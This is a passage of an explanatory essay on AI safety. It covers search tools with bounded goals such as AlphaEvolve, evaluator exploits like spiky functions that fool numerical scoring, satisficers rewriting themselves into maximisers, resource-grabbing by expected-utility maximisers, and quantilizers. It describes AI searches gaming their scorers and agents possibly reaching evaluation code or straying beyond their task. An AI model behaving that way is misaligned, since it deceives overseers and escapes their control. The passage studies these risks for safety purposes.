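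Readers then argued about whether even a chess plan could be written in advance. They asked if a perfect book could let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then world champion. Martin Randall took one promising opening and multiplied together how often players had made the expected reply at each move. After six moves, the book would match only about 20 per cent of games, and he estimated that a typical game needs about 30 moves. Soares accepted that people can shorten some plans without adding a full reasoning system, and he wasn't sure that a cancer cure would need such a system.

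His list leaves out a useful case, in which people are the reasoning system. An influenza plan might say "open a second clinic if weekly admissions pass 50" and leave every other surprise to the health department. This plan is probably weaker than one that puts a very capable AI in charge all winter, so a search that ranks plans only by forecast deaths would place it lower, even though most officials would prefer it.

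### How a higher bar changes the mix

A small calculation shows how a demanding goal could make a search return mostly harmful plans. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a tool for Problem B draws plans at random and returns the first one whose forecast reduction in deaths passes a bar. One plan in a million is harmful and scores extremely well. It might confine everyone over 65 to their homes from October to April, which would prevent a large share of influenza deaths. These plans pass any bar the department sets. Nearly all the other plans are safe, though most are useless. If *h* is the fraction of all plans that are harmful and pass, and *s* is the fraction that are safe and pass, then

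harmful share of passing plans = h / (h + s)

With a low bar, one safe plan in 100 passes, and the harmful share of the plans that pass is 0.000001 / 0.010001, or about 0.01 per cent. The department then raises the bar until only one safe plan in 10 million passes, and the harmful share rises to 0.000001 / 0.0000011, or about 91 per cent.

| Safe plans that pass | Harmful plans that pass | Harmful share of passing plans | Average number of plans drawn per pass |
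|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 50% | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 91% | 909,000 |

By the bottom of the table, the higher bar has removed almost all the safe plans, while the harmful ones are no more common than at the top. The calculation doesn't depend on the tool's motives or on who carries out the plan.

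The result depends on harmful plans being more likely than acceptable ones to pass as the bar rises. If a higher bar removed both kinds at the same rate, the harmful share would stay at 0.01 per cent. There are two reasons to expect a difference. A plan that ignores people's rights can use more methods, and a plan can score well because the evaluator misjudges it. If the epidemic model is trained on recorded deaths, for example, it may give an excellent score to a plan under which doctors stop testing for influenza. Once the bar is higher than any acceptable plan can reach, only harmful plans and plans the evaluator has misjudged can pass.

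Real searches also don't draw plans at random, which weakens Wentworth's counting argument. A language model trained on human writing mostly produces plans like the ones people have written, and few of those involve locking up the elderly, so the harmful fraction may start much lower than in a list of every conceivable plan. Quantilizers are designed to keep this advantage by choosing among ordinary options. A search that repeatedly uses scores to guide its next attempts can lose it, because each round may move further from anything a person would have suggested.

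### What the tool is able to express

The harmful fraction also depends on which outputs the tool can produce. In Problem A, a procedure the size of Strassen's needs 84 coefficients. If each can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁸⁴ possible procedures, or roughly 10⁴⁰. Most of them don't work, but none is a plan to confine pensioners or connect a model to a bank account. Safety depends on the range of things an output can describe or do, which can be very narrow even when the number of possible outputs is huge.

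Cancer treatment shows the same difference. If a tool can only propose a chemical mixture for doctors to inject, a power-seeking answer would have to be something like a swarm of tiny machines that takes over laboratories and does the research. That would require vast numbers of parts working together, so such answers are probably far rarer than real treatments. An ordinary bad answer would be a mixture that kills the patient along with the tumour. If the tool instead writes a program for an internet server, the program must gain some influence over people and equipment before it can treat anyone. From there, it is a much shorter step to gaining more influence than the treatment needs.

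The health department could narrow Problem B in a similar way, by giving the tool a form to fill in instead of asking for free-text advice. The form would have fields for how many vaccine doses each care home gets, which schools get ventilation equipment, and when the clinics open. Suppose the form reduces high-scoring harmful plans to one in a trillion, another invented number, while one safe plan in 10 million still passes the highest bar. The harmful share then falls from 91 per cent to 0.001 per cent. Some bad answers would remain, such as sending every dose to the homes with the best records.

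The form's drawback is that the tool can no longer suggest anything the department did not think to include. It could not propose a phone line for sick people who live alone, for example, unless someone had added a field for it. The department may have wanted a capable search to find ideas like that. A free-text box for "other measures" would allow such ideas again, but it would also allow Armstrong's plan.

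*Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* argues for a similar restriction inside a planner. A system that picks the best of all possible plans has to consider even those it is most likely to overrate, and it must avoid overrating any of them. A wiser planner would rule out large parts of the search space and choose carefully what to think about next. The argument is about how agents should plan, but it applies equally to a tool with an imperfect evaluator.

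Problem A can have a broad output too. A list of coefficients can only be used to multiply matrices, correctly or not. But if the tool returns a finished program and a script installs it automatically, the program could also delete files or open a network connection, and a check that it multiplies matrices correctly would not detect either.

In a 2021 text conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how far such restrictions could go. Yudkowsky argued that "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world", so calling a task intellectual does not make it safe. But he thought it plausible, though not certain, that people could build a fairly shallow system to produce a machine-readable proof of one famous conjecture. He considered science more dangerous, partly because humans have to judge the answers. He also said that a scientific system must form hypotheses about the real world, and that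 designing an experiment means searching for actions with particular consequences. He thought the danger would be intermediate for a system that only analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran.

Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that he couldn't think of any use for such restricted systems that would stop other people's AIs from destroying the world. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects one tool to prevent that outcome, but it doesn't affect whether a search for matrix procedures is safe or worth running.

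### When a reader can check the plan

Human inspection would solve the problem if people could reliably recognise bad plans that they could not have invented themselves. They can do this for Problem A. Few people could have discovered Strassen's procedure, but a patient student can check it by hand. The check requires only the algebra on the page, and a persuasive argument for the procedure does not affect whether that algebra is correct.

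Some answers can be checked by experiment instead. Nobody could read the DNA sequence for Yudkowsky's cancer protein and confirm that the protein works, but a laboratory could make it and test it on cells in a dish. A bad result would waste some time and materials. Even after a good result, doctors would need to test whether the protein was safe in patients, in small steps that they could stop.

A reader can check less in Problem B. An accountant can verify the budget and a pharmacist can confirm how many doses will arrive, but neither can tell from the plan how frightened residents will behave in January, or whether a rule meant for one winter will become permanent. To answer those questions, the reader has to rely on the same kind of forecast that produced the plan's high score.

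A plan's description can also leave out whatever the evaluator leaves out. Notes by a commenter named Eli describe this failure in a design that ranks plans using a model of human preferences and then shows people the best ones. If the model lacks something people care about, an abhorrent plan can rank highly, and the display will not flag the abhorrent part. Suppose the influenza tool has no measure of loneliness. It could recommend banning all visits to care homes until spring, and its summary could list this as "infection control at entrances" beside figures for deaths, beds and cost, with every statement true. Eli thinks it would help somewhat if large teams spent a long time exploring simulations of each plan's effects, though a simulation can have the same gaps.

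Two readers of *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argued about whether careful judgement could guide the search. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, saw no great difference between good plans making up 1 per cent of all plans and making up 0.00000001 per cent. Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so finding a good plan takes about 7 bits in the first case and 33 in the second. Oliver Habryka replied that if a person needs ten hours to judge one plan, judging 100 million would take about 100,000 years. His estimate was too low, since Steinhardt's percentage implies 10 billion plans for each good one.

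In response, Steinhardt proposed training a network to imitate people's judgements and do most of the scoring. People could also compare plans instead of only accepting or rejecting them, so the network would learn from plans that were merely better than others. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like one. Habryka doubted that the method works for every problem. He noted that anyone can tell when a self-driving car has crashed, but that doesn't make it easy to build one that never crashes.

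The method has another weakness when it is used for a planning tool. The search looks for plans that the imitation network scores highly, and that network will have its own errors as well as the blind spots of the people it learned from. Long plans are also harder to judge than a backflip, because people can watch a whole backflip in a few seconds but can't see in advance how a winter will go.

Inspection still helps when the reviewers' mistakes have little to do with how the search selects plans. At the highest bar in the invented example, 91 per cent of passing plans are harmful. Suppose a reviewer catches 99 out of 100 harmful plans and approves every safe one. The reviewer would read about ten plans for each one approved, and about 9 per cent of the approved plans would be harmful. That is a large improvement, but still an unacceptable risk for a whole city. If the search had ranked its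 plans by how likely the reviewer was to approve them, the reviewer would catch far fewer than 99 in 100 harmful plans.

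## Language models inside search programs with automatic checkers

On Problem A, a program can do the reviewer's job, and researchers have built search tools around this kind of check since 2023. In these tools, a general language model proposes computer programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and a simple outer loop keeps the better ones and prompts the model for more. Of existing systems, these are the closest to a reduced-goal search tool.

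The first was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023. Language models often make plausible but false statements. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues dealt with this in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* by pairing a model with an evaluator, so that false suggestions score badly. FunSearch looked for short Python functions that construct mathematical objects. It found larger cap sets (sets of points on a special kind of grid with no three in a line) than mathematicians had known, and better rules for packing items of different sizes into as few boxes as possible.

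FunSearch's main successor is AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch worked on functions of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from a small model, and gained nothing from a larger one. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. It also performs better with a better model, so this narrow tool becomes more powerful as general models improve.

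### One round on Problem A

For two 4 × 4 matrices, Strassen's method, applied to blocks and then again within each block, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. The question is whether 48 would be enough. The user describes the problem in words, writes the evaluator and supplies a starting program, which can be very crude. Markers in the file show which parts of the code the system may change.

Novikov and colleagues did not evolve the multiplication procedure directly. They evolved a program that searches for one. A round of the loop goes roughly like this:

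1. The outer loop picks a stored program to improve and a few others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, the instructions and any background the user has added.
2. The language model returns a set of edits, each giving a passage of code to find and a passage to replace it with. An edit might change how the program picks its first guess at the coefficients.
3. The loop applies the edits, and the evaluator runs the new program for a limited time. It can start with an easy case and drop any program that fails it.
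4. The evaluator checks the procedure that the program found and counts its multiplications. AlphaEvolve treats higher scores as better, so a correct procedure could score −49 or −48.
5. The loop stores the program and its scores in a database.
6. The next prompt draws on the database again, usually on the programs with better scores.

One of the evolved programs found a procedure with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues describe it as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. Written out, the procedure is a list of 2,304 coefficients. Applied repeatedly to blocks, it would multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices with about 255 million multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method. A later variant, listed in a University of Lille catalogue, has the same count but needs no complex coefficients.

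### Where the goal and the skill are

The user sets the goal by writing an evaluator before the run, outside the code that the model may edit. Most of the skill comes from the model. Novikov and colleagues used two general models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones, so the tool has a narrow goal but very broad knowledge. It also does not change the model's weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with TTT-Discover, which adapts the weights to the problem at hand.

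Each call ends when the model returns its edits, and only the database carries information over to the next call. The model does not choose which problem to solve, judge whether a result is good enough, or decide what to do with it. Two optional settings do give the model some influence over what the search favours. A user can have a model grade qualities that are hard to code, such as simplicity, or let it write some of the instructions for later prompts.

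The loop as a whole "wants" a high score in Soares's behavioural sense, because it keeps returning to that target after thousands of failed attempts. But it can pursue the score only by editing a program, so it has very few ways to get past an obstacle outside the file.

### What AlphaEvolve found

Novikov and colleagues report improvements for 14 matrix-multiplication problems. They also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent. Many of the constructions it matched were probably already the best possible. Some improvements were tiny. On a problem that Paul Erdős posed about how two functions overlap, the best bound fell from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

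Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. According to Google's figures, which Garattoni reports in *Nova IA do Google é capaz de criar e aperfeiçoar algoritmos*, better scheduling in its data centres saved 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity, and other changes made training Gemini 1 per cent faster. Gemini is the model inside AlphaEvolve, so a tool with a bounded goal helped slightly to build more capable general models. The tool's design does not limit what its users do with the answers.

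In November 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues reported a larger test of AlphaEvolve in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, using 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The mathematician Terence Tao took part, as did Adam Zsolt Wagner, who had helped build AlphaEvolve, so the test wasn't fully independent. They report that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They also describe its failures, even on problems they had tried only briefly.

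| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 cubes of side 1 | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
| Lowest energy of 306 electrons on a sphere | 43,862.5698 | 43,862.5698 |
| Greatest distance between the closest two of 200 points on a sphere | 0.26099 | 0.26082 |
| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s in which sums over evenly spaced terms stay between −2 and 2 | 1,160 | 200, or 380 with a hint |

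For the electron and point-spacing problems, Georgiev and colleagues usually ran AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode. Each candidate is a program that searches for a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can then set off millions of quick trials. On one problem, a cheap model run many times beat the published bound for a few dollars.

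Expert advice made a large difference. In the last row of the table, the hint was to try sequences built by multiplying earlier terms. On a problem about difference sets, AlphaEvolve beat the old record only after the researchers gave it code for a known construction. In another case, they told it only that a smaller construction was possible, and it soon found constructions much closer to that size. Georgiev and colleagues say that subject experts always got better results than other users.

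Leaving the purpose out of the prompt did not keep it hidden. In one experiment, researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a function that would score well on an undisclosed test having "something to do with number theory". The test was related to the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are. AlphaEvolve's outputs soon used the Möbius function, a standard tool for this problem, although the final score of 0.938 was below the known bound of about 0.993. A model may recognise a problem from very little information, which complicates attempts to make a tool safer by preventing it from inferring the wider world.

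### High scores that were wrong

The first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted was to find how strongly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, compared with the square of its total area. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas numerically. Every run ended with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and received an impossibly high score.

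For example, suppose the scoring code estimates the area under a curve by averaging its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A curve with a very narrow spike at each of those points, and zero height everywhere else, has a large estimated area but almost no real area. The search can exploit this error without identifying it, because edits that make the curve spikier raise the score and the loop keeps them.

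Georgiev and colleagues describe similar leaks. Some evaluators tested whether a function was positive only at selected points, so candidates could break the rule between them. Others relied on a cheap language model, and candidates benefited from its mistakes. Separately, searches drifted towards trivial answers that met the rules but were uninformative. In one search for a counterexample, the researchers had to add a penalty for nearly constant candidates.

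These exploits result from the same selection effect as the influenza example, in a system with no aims outside its score, so they are poor evidence that a model wants to deceive anyone. They are better evidence that a search with a bounded goal can still produce misleading results, because it optimises the code that scores it, and that code may not measure what its author intended.

The exploit in the overlap problem was easy to catch. Mathematicians had already proved that the true value is at most 0.411, so any higher score had to be wrong. The best known construction gives about 0.37, so an exploit that scored 0.39 would have looked like a real advance, and only a separate check could have exposed it.

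Searching without regard to what people expect can also be useful. On a problem about the roots of polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew the full set of possible values and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it. Its results contradicted them. In this case the evaluator was right, and the researchers had overlooked the effect of requiring the roots to add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities based on the results, and another mathematician later proved both. Since loopholes and discoveries both raise the score, the search loop may be unable to distinguish them.

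To tell them apart, Georgiev and colleagues used checks that differed from the evaluator. For one problem, they had a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals and a slower one that used exact fractions. For the touching spheres, they used known mathematics to show that a nearly perfect arrangement could be made exact. For some constructions, another Google system, Deep Think, wrote a proof. A third, AlphaProof, turned one of these proofs into a form that a computer could verify line by line. When the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, the researchers checked them by hand.

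An exploit on the overlap problem wasted computing time and a few people's attention. A false function does nothing by itself, and nobody used it before checking it. The same kind of scoring error could do much more harm in a search for a data centre's scheduling rule, because the rule would control machines. If the evaluator counted cancelled jobs as finished, the search might favour a rule that cancels slow jobs, and a company that installed the winning rule automatically would lose work.

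Candidate programs can also have effects before anyone installs them, because the evaluator has to run their code. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve runs them in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer. Without that isolation, a candidate could alter files or contact other machines, just as agents have sometimes strayed from their assigned task when their environment allowed it.

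Some overfitting is harder to notice than an impossible score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The programs became steadily more complicated during the run and scored well on the measure that guided the search, but on separate test data they improved on the starting program by less than that measure had suggested. This can happen without cheating, because repeated selection on one set of examples tends to favour designs that suit those examples.

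### Which problems have a usable checker

AlphaEvolve needs a score it can compute thousands of times. Novikov and colleagues say it can reasonably use about 100 hours of computing on one candidate. A thousand candidates would then take 100,000 hours, which a large company can spread over many machines. A true test of Problem B takes a winter, so testing a thousand candidate plans would require a thousand winters, or a thousand similar cities willing to take part. Novikov and colleagues therefore exclude tasks that require manual experiments.

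Even an exact, fast check may not guide a search well, because the search advances by small improvements and needs a score that shows which failures came close. A proof checker is exact, but a result of "invalid" gives little guidance on what to try next. On a problem about arranging cylinders so that each touches all the others, Georgiev and colleagues got better results faster with a score that changed smoothly with the distances between cylinders than with a count of touching pairs. A smooth score is another proxy for the real goal, so it is safest to use it during the search and apply the exact test to the final answer.

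| Problem | What a program can check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix procedure | Correctness and number of multiplications | Speed on a particular chip |
| Packing shapes | Sizes and overlaps | Rounding errors, until someone proves the result |
| Faster version of existing code | Running time, and the same output on test cases | Cases that the tests omit |
| Proof of a conjecture | Every step, if the proof is in formal language | Little guidance from a failed attempt |
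| Classifier | Accuracy on collected examples | New kinds of example |
| Medicine | Predicted chemistry | Effects in patients |
| Influenza plan | Budget, doses and a forecast | What happens next winter |

Even in mathematics, the method is mostly limited to showing that something exists. An arrangement of 593 touching spheres in 11 dimensions proves that 593 is possible but doesn't rule out 594, and the best proven upper limit is 868. Georgiev and colleagues failed to find counterexamples to several famous conjectures, but this only weakly supports them, because a counterexample might exist in a form the search never tried.

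A finite object can sometimes help prove a much more general result. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes a search for a gadget, a small network with special properties, to study the problem of dividing a network's nodes into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between groups. AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 nodes, in which some connections had 1,429 times the weight of others. A proof using this gadget set a new limit on how closely any efficient program can approximate the best division, assuming a standard conjecture about hard problems. People had already reduced the general question to a finite one, so the search did not have to consider every possible network.

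That kind of preparation takes expertise. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours on average to set up a problem, but most of their problems came from the literature with clear definitions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The probe researchers also report a large overhead in building and revising the environment for a run. For a less familiar problem, writing the evaluator may be most of the work.

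Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics, but that nobody had found time to assemble from standard ideas. They think it is poorly suited to problems that need a deep new insight. It can still do a lot of valuable work, particularly in computing, where a small saving repeats millions of times. Most problems in medicine and public policy are unsuitable, at least until someone finds a part of the problem that a program can score.

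### Newer tools and more autonomous ones

These tools have continued to progress, some with more complex designs than others. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) changes the kind of program the model has to write and adds a classical method for escaping from solutions that are only decent, which gave better results in its tests. The circle-packing project is simpler, using one script, one model call per round and no database of programs. It reports ten new records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings, for $28 in total. A separate verifier checks each solution. Znews, a Vietnamese news site, reports in *Google gây sốc* that AlphaEvolve later raised five lower bounds on Ramsey numbers by one each. Ramsey numbers measure how large a network can get before a certain pattern must appear.

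Other developers have given the part that proposes candidates more freedom. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses persistent agents that design and run their own experiments, whereas AlphaEvolve uses a fresh model call for each set of edits. AgenticEvolve's public archive includes audits of access to the evaluation, a sensible precaution because an agent that can run experiments may be able to reach the code that scores it. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of agents with mathematical checks of correctness. The final check in such systems can stay just as strict, but it does not restrict what the agents do while they look for an answer.

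Fair comparisons exist for some of the search programs. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat the results Google reported for AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems. It also beat two other open systems on six of nine when all three had the same budget. The first comparison is less controlled because it relies on reported results.

Comparisons with more autonomous research systems are harder. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that produced several mathematics papers with minimal human intervention. It also describes how the computer scientist Donald Knuth used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to solve a long-standing problem about routes through a network. AlphaEvolve's results are mostly constructions that a program can score, whereas a paper may contain an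 argument that a person has to read. Because the systems worked on different problems with different amounts of human help, their results cannot show how much mathematical ability a developer gives up by choosing the narrower design. A fair test would give both kinds of system the same problems, underlying model, budget and expert hints, and use an evaluator that neither could change.

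## Limits on how hard the system optimises

AlphaEvolve stops when its users' computing budget runs out. Its goal gives it no reason to stop earlier, since finding a procedure with 48 multiplications doesn't rule out one with 47. Any capable search needs a limit like this, because even a small goal can justify a very large effort.

Suppose a system has one task for the winter and a 99 per cent chance of completing it. Renting more computers would raise the chance to 99.9 per cent. If success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, the extra computers raise expected utility from 0.99 to 0.999, so a system that maximises expected utility rents them. It would steal computers just as readily, because its utility function doesn't penalise theft. The next batch might add 0.09 percentage points and the one after that 0.009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the system always has a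 reason to acquire more.

Designers could penalise the system for effort. If each hour of computing lowers its utility by 0.0001, the system will use at most 90 hours to gain that extra 0.009. But a penalty only discourages the use of resources that the designers thought to meter, and an hour on a hijacked computer may carry no penalty.

A fixed cap, such as halting the program after an hour, is simpler, but it has to cover every part of the system. Arbital points out that a bounded top-level goal is not enough if some subprocess still tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible". On a sealed computer, that subprocess would probably just waste electricity, but if it were a capable planner with network access, it would have the same reason to gather resources as any other maximiser. AlphaEvolve's search mode caps its parts this way, with a time limit on each candidate program.

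### When "good enough" favours a maximiser

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold, as in Arbital's 0.95 rule for the cauldron. The rule removes the pressure to keep adding water but does not forbid adding more. Flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron, so that plan passes. So does a plan that fills the cauldron by one o'clock and then destroys the world.

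Armstrong described a further problem in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Suppose a satisficer can rewrite its own code. For any utility function U,

E(U, if an agent maximising U exists) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisficing U exists)

because the maximiser always makes the choice with the higher expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. Turning itself into a maximiser is therefore one way for the satisficer to reach its threshold. If the task is complicated and the rewrite is easy, it may be the simplest way.

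A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to get 10 instead. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, since they meet her target, so her expected total is (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is too low. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser before the toss, she would hold out for the 10, and her expected total would be (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, which meets the target.

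Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong agreed, but noted that it would also have no reason to stay the same, because both options meet the threshold and the definition allows either one. He considered also requiring that expected utility never fall below the threshold later, but the system could meet that requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off so that it never received bad news.

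The definition also allows absurd gambles. One reader noted that a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it passes a threshold of 9. Capping each outcome at 9 before calculating the expected value would rule this gamble out, but the system would then be a maximiser with a bounded utility function, as the broomstick was.

Armstrong's argument applies only to systems that can change their own code or launch another program, and many reduced-goal tools can do neither. The gap in the definition still affects these tools, because when hundreds of influenza plans pass, the one the health department receives depends on the order in which the search considers them. A search that starts from ordinary plans and stops at the first one to pass will usually return an ordinary plan, but this becomes less likely as the bar rises and fewer safe plans pass.

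In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses "mild optimisation" for the property that a threshold fails to capture. A mildly optimising system told to paint one car pink paints it and stops. It does not search for every loophole in its instructions or approve of building a second system that optimises harder. Yudkowsky presents mild optimisation as an open problem, and the best-developed attempt to solve it replaces the threshold with random selection.

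### Drawing lots among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. She presented it at a workshop in 2016, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution γ over ordinary options. For Problem B, γ(*a*) could be the probability that an experienced health official would write plan *a*. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps the top plans that together make up a fraction *q* of the total probability. It then picks one of those at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

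With *q* = 1, the quantilizer imitates officials. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the best 1 per cent of what they might write. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser, though only over plans that an official might conceivably write.

The safety guarantee follows in two steps. The plans that survive had a total probability of *q*, so dividing each of their probabilities by *q* makes them add up to 1. Every other plan gets a probability of 0. If Q(*a*) is the chance that the quantilizer picks plan *a*, then for every plan

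Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* does, which can be any number from zero up. Multiplying both sides by c(*a*) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of ordinary plans. This bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or why. If one ordinary plan in a million is a disaster, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a disaster.

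Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves higher expected utility. A rule that gave some plan *a* a probability above γ(*a*)/*q* would break the guarantee if all the harm lay in that plan. A quantilizer maximises expected utility under this limit because it gives the highest-scoring plans as much probability as the limit allows.

An invented example shows the guarantee's drawback. Suppose the number of deaths that ordinary influenza plans prevent follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. One plan in a million is harmful, which is too few to affect the averages much except at the very top of the range.

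| *q* | Average deaths prevented, if forecasts are right | Upper bound on the chance of a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 50 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 68 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 77 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99 | 1, so no protection |
| 1 in 10 million | 104 | 10, so no protection |

A city that would be happy with 77 gets most of the benefit of selection at a small risk. If a plan has to prevent more than 100 deaths to be worth adopting, the department needs *q* to be so small that the bound exceeds 1, which no probability can do anyway. The guarantee is therefore worthless for problems on which ordinary plans almost never succeed.

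Alex Altair asked in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) whether a quantilizer could also discard the highest-scoring options. A commenter agreed that this helps if most of the danger lies in options that score above, say, 99.99 per cent of the others, and if an option at the 99th percentile is good enough. Stacking blocks meets both conditions, but the cutoff doesn't help with a problem that only the discarded options would have solved.

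### Where the ordinary options come from

The guarantee depends on γ being safe to sample from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares γ to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where picking at random is very likely safe even without inspecting any of them. The paper leaves open how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. The error is hard to estimate by inspection. If experts read 3,000 ordinary influenza plans and find no disasters, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of disasters is below 1 in 1,000. With *q* = 0.01, that only limits the chance of the system picking a disastrous plan to 10 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million, they would have to read about three million plans and find no disasters.

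γ is also the quantilizer's defence against Armstrong's argument. MIRI notes that building a maximiser may be an excellent way to satisfice, but a quantilizer will rarely do it if γ treats delegation to a maximiser as bizarre. This defence gets weaker as habits change. A health official in 2015 would almost never have handed the winter's schedule to an autonomous AI system, but one in 2026 might do it after a sales call, and a γ that copied such officials would include the plan.

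γ gives much less protection when it doesn't reflect human habits. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers, among other decision rules, using a γ that gives every outcome the same probability. In the earlier example with four resting places, one of them "off", a quantilizer with this γ and *q* = ½ picks at random from the two places with the highest rewards. Averaged over all 24 ways of arranging the rewards, it ends up "off" a quarter of the time, the same as a maximiser.

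### Using a quantilizer every week

The city's department will probably use its tool more than once. If it asks for a new plan every week for 20 weeks, and each plan has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful plan is at most 1 in 500. After 10,000 plans, the bound on the expected number of harmful plans reaches one. The guarantee weakens with use, but this is tolerable because the risk grows only in proportion to the number of plans.

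A quantilizer can raise the risk of harm much more when the harm comes from a combination of decisions. Each Monday the department borrows nurses from one hospital ward. Officials choose the children's ward 1 time in 100. Losing nurses once does the ward no harm, but losing them three weeks in a row would close it. If officials choose independently each week, the chance of this in any three-week period is one in a million. If borrowing from the children's ward always scores highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks it every Monday, and the ward is certain to close. The chance of closure has risen by a factor of a million, which is (1/*q*)³, although each decision was at most 100 times more likely than usual.

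The department could instead apply the quantilizer to the whole three-week schedule, which restores the factor of 100 but reduces performance. Keeping the best 1 per cent of three-week schedules is about as selective as keeping the best 22 per cent of options each week. For 20-week schedules, keeping the best 1 per cent is equivalent to keeping the best 79 per cent each week, which is barely more ambitious than copying the officials.

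Vanessa Kosoy proposed a middle course in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018), which treats the unknown harm as a penalty subtracted from the reward at each step. She showed that a computer can find the resulting policy in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The method assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harms at each step. It could handle the nurse example only if the model's description of each week recorded which wards had already lost staff.

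### Three small games

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea on games in which the score given to the system differed from what the designer wanted. In each game, it compared quantilizers, which imitated the best-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations, with a system that imitated all the demonstrations and one that used reinforcement learning to maximise the score.

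In one game, a car in a valley is meant to reach a finishing line as soon as possible, but its score measures only how far right it is. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing. In another, a simulated one-legged robot is meant to hop forward, but its score measures how far it leans. The maximiser leaned over and fell. In the last, a pinball game, a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table, which Carey counted as cheating.

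The quantilizers beat the maximiser on the designer's real measure in all three games. The strictest quantilizer also did much better at hopping than a system that just copied people, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than that system in the other two games. The pinball result is particularly awkward because pinball was the only game that met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee.

Carey also worked out when those conditions hold. A quantilizer gives the best guarantee when the score may badly overrate an option but can underrate it only by a limited amount. In the reverse case, either pure imitation or pure maximisation has a better guarantee. If neither error is limited, only imitation has a guarantee. This last case may be common in public policy. An ordinary decision, such as where to open a clinic, can have large good and bad effects that nobody forecasts. These effects may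 roughly cancel out across ordinary decisions, but a quantilizer selects on a score that omits them, so it can keep the bad effects and lose the good ones.

### What language-model developers already do

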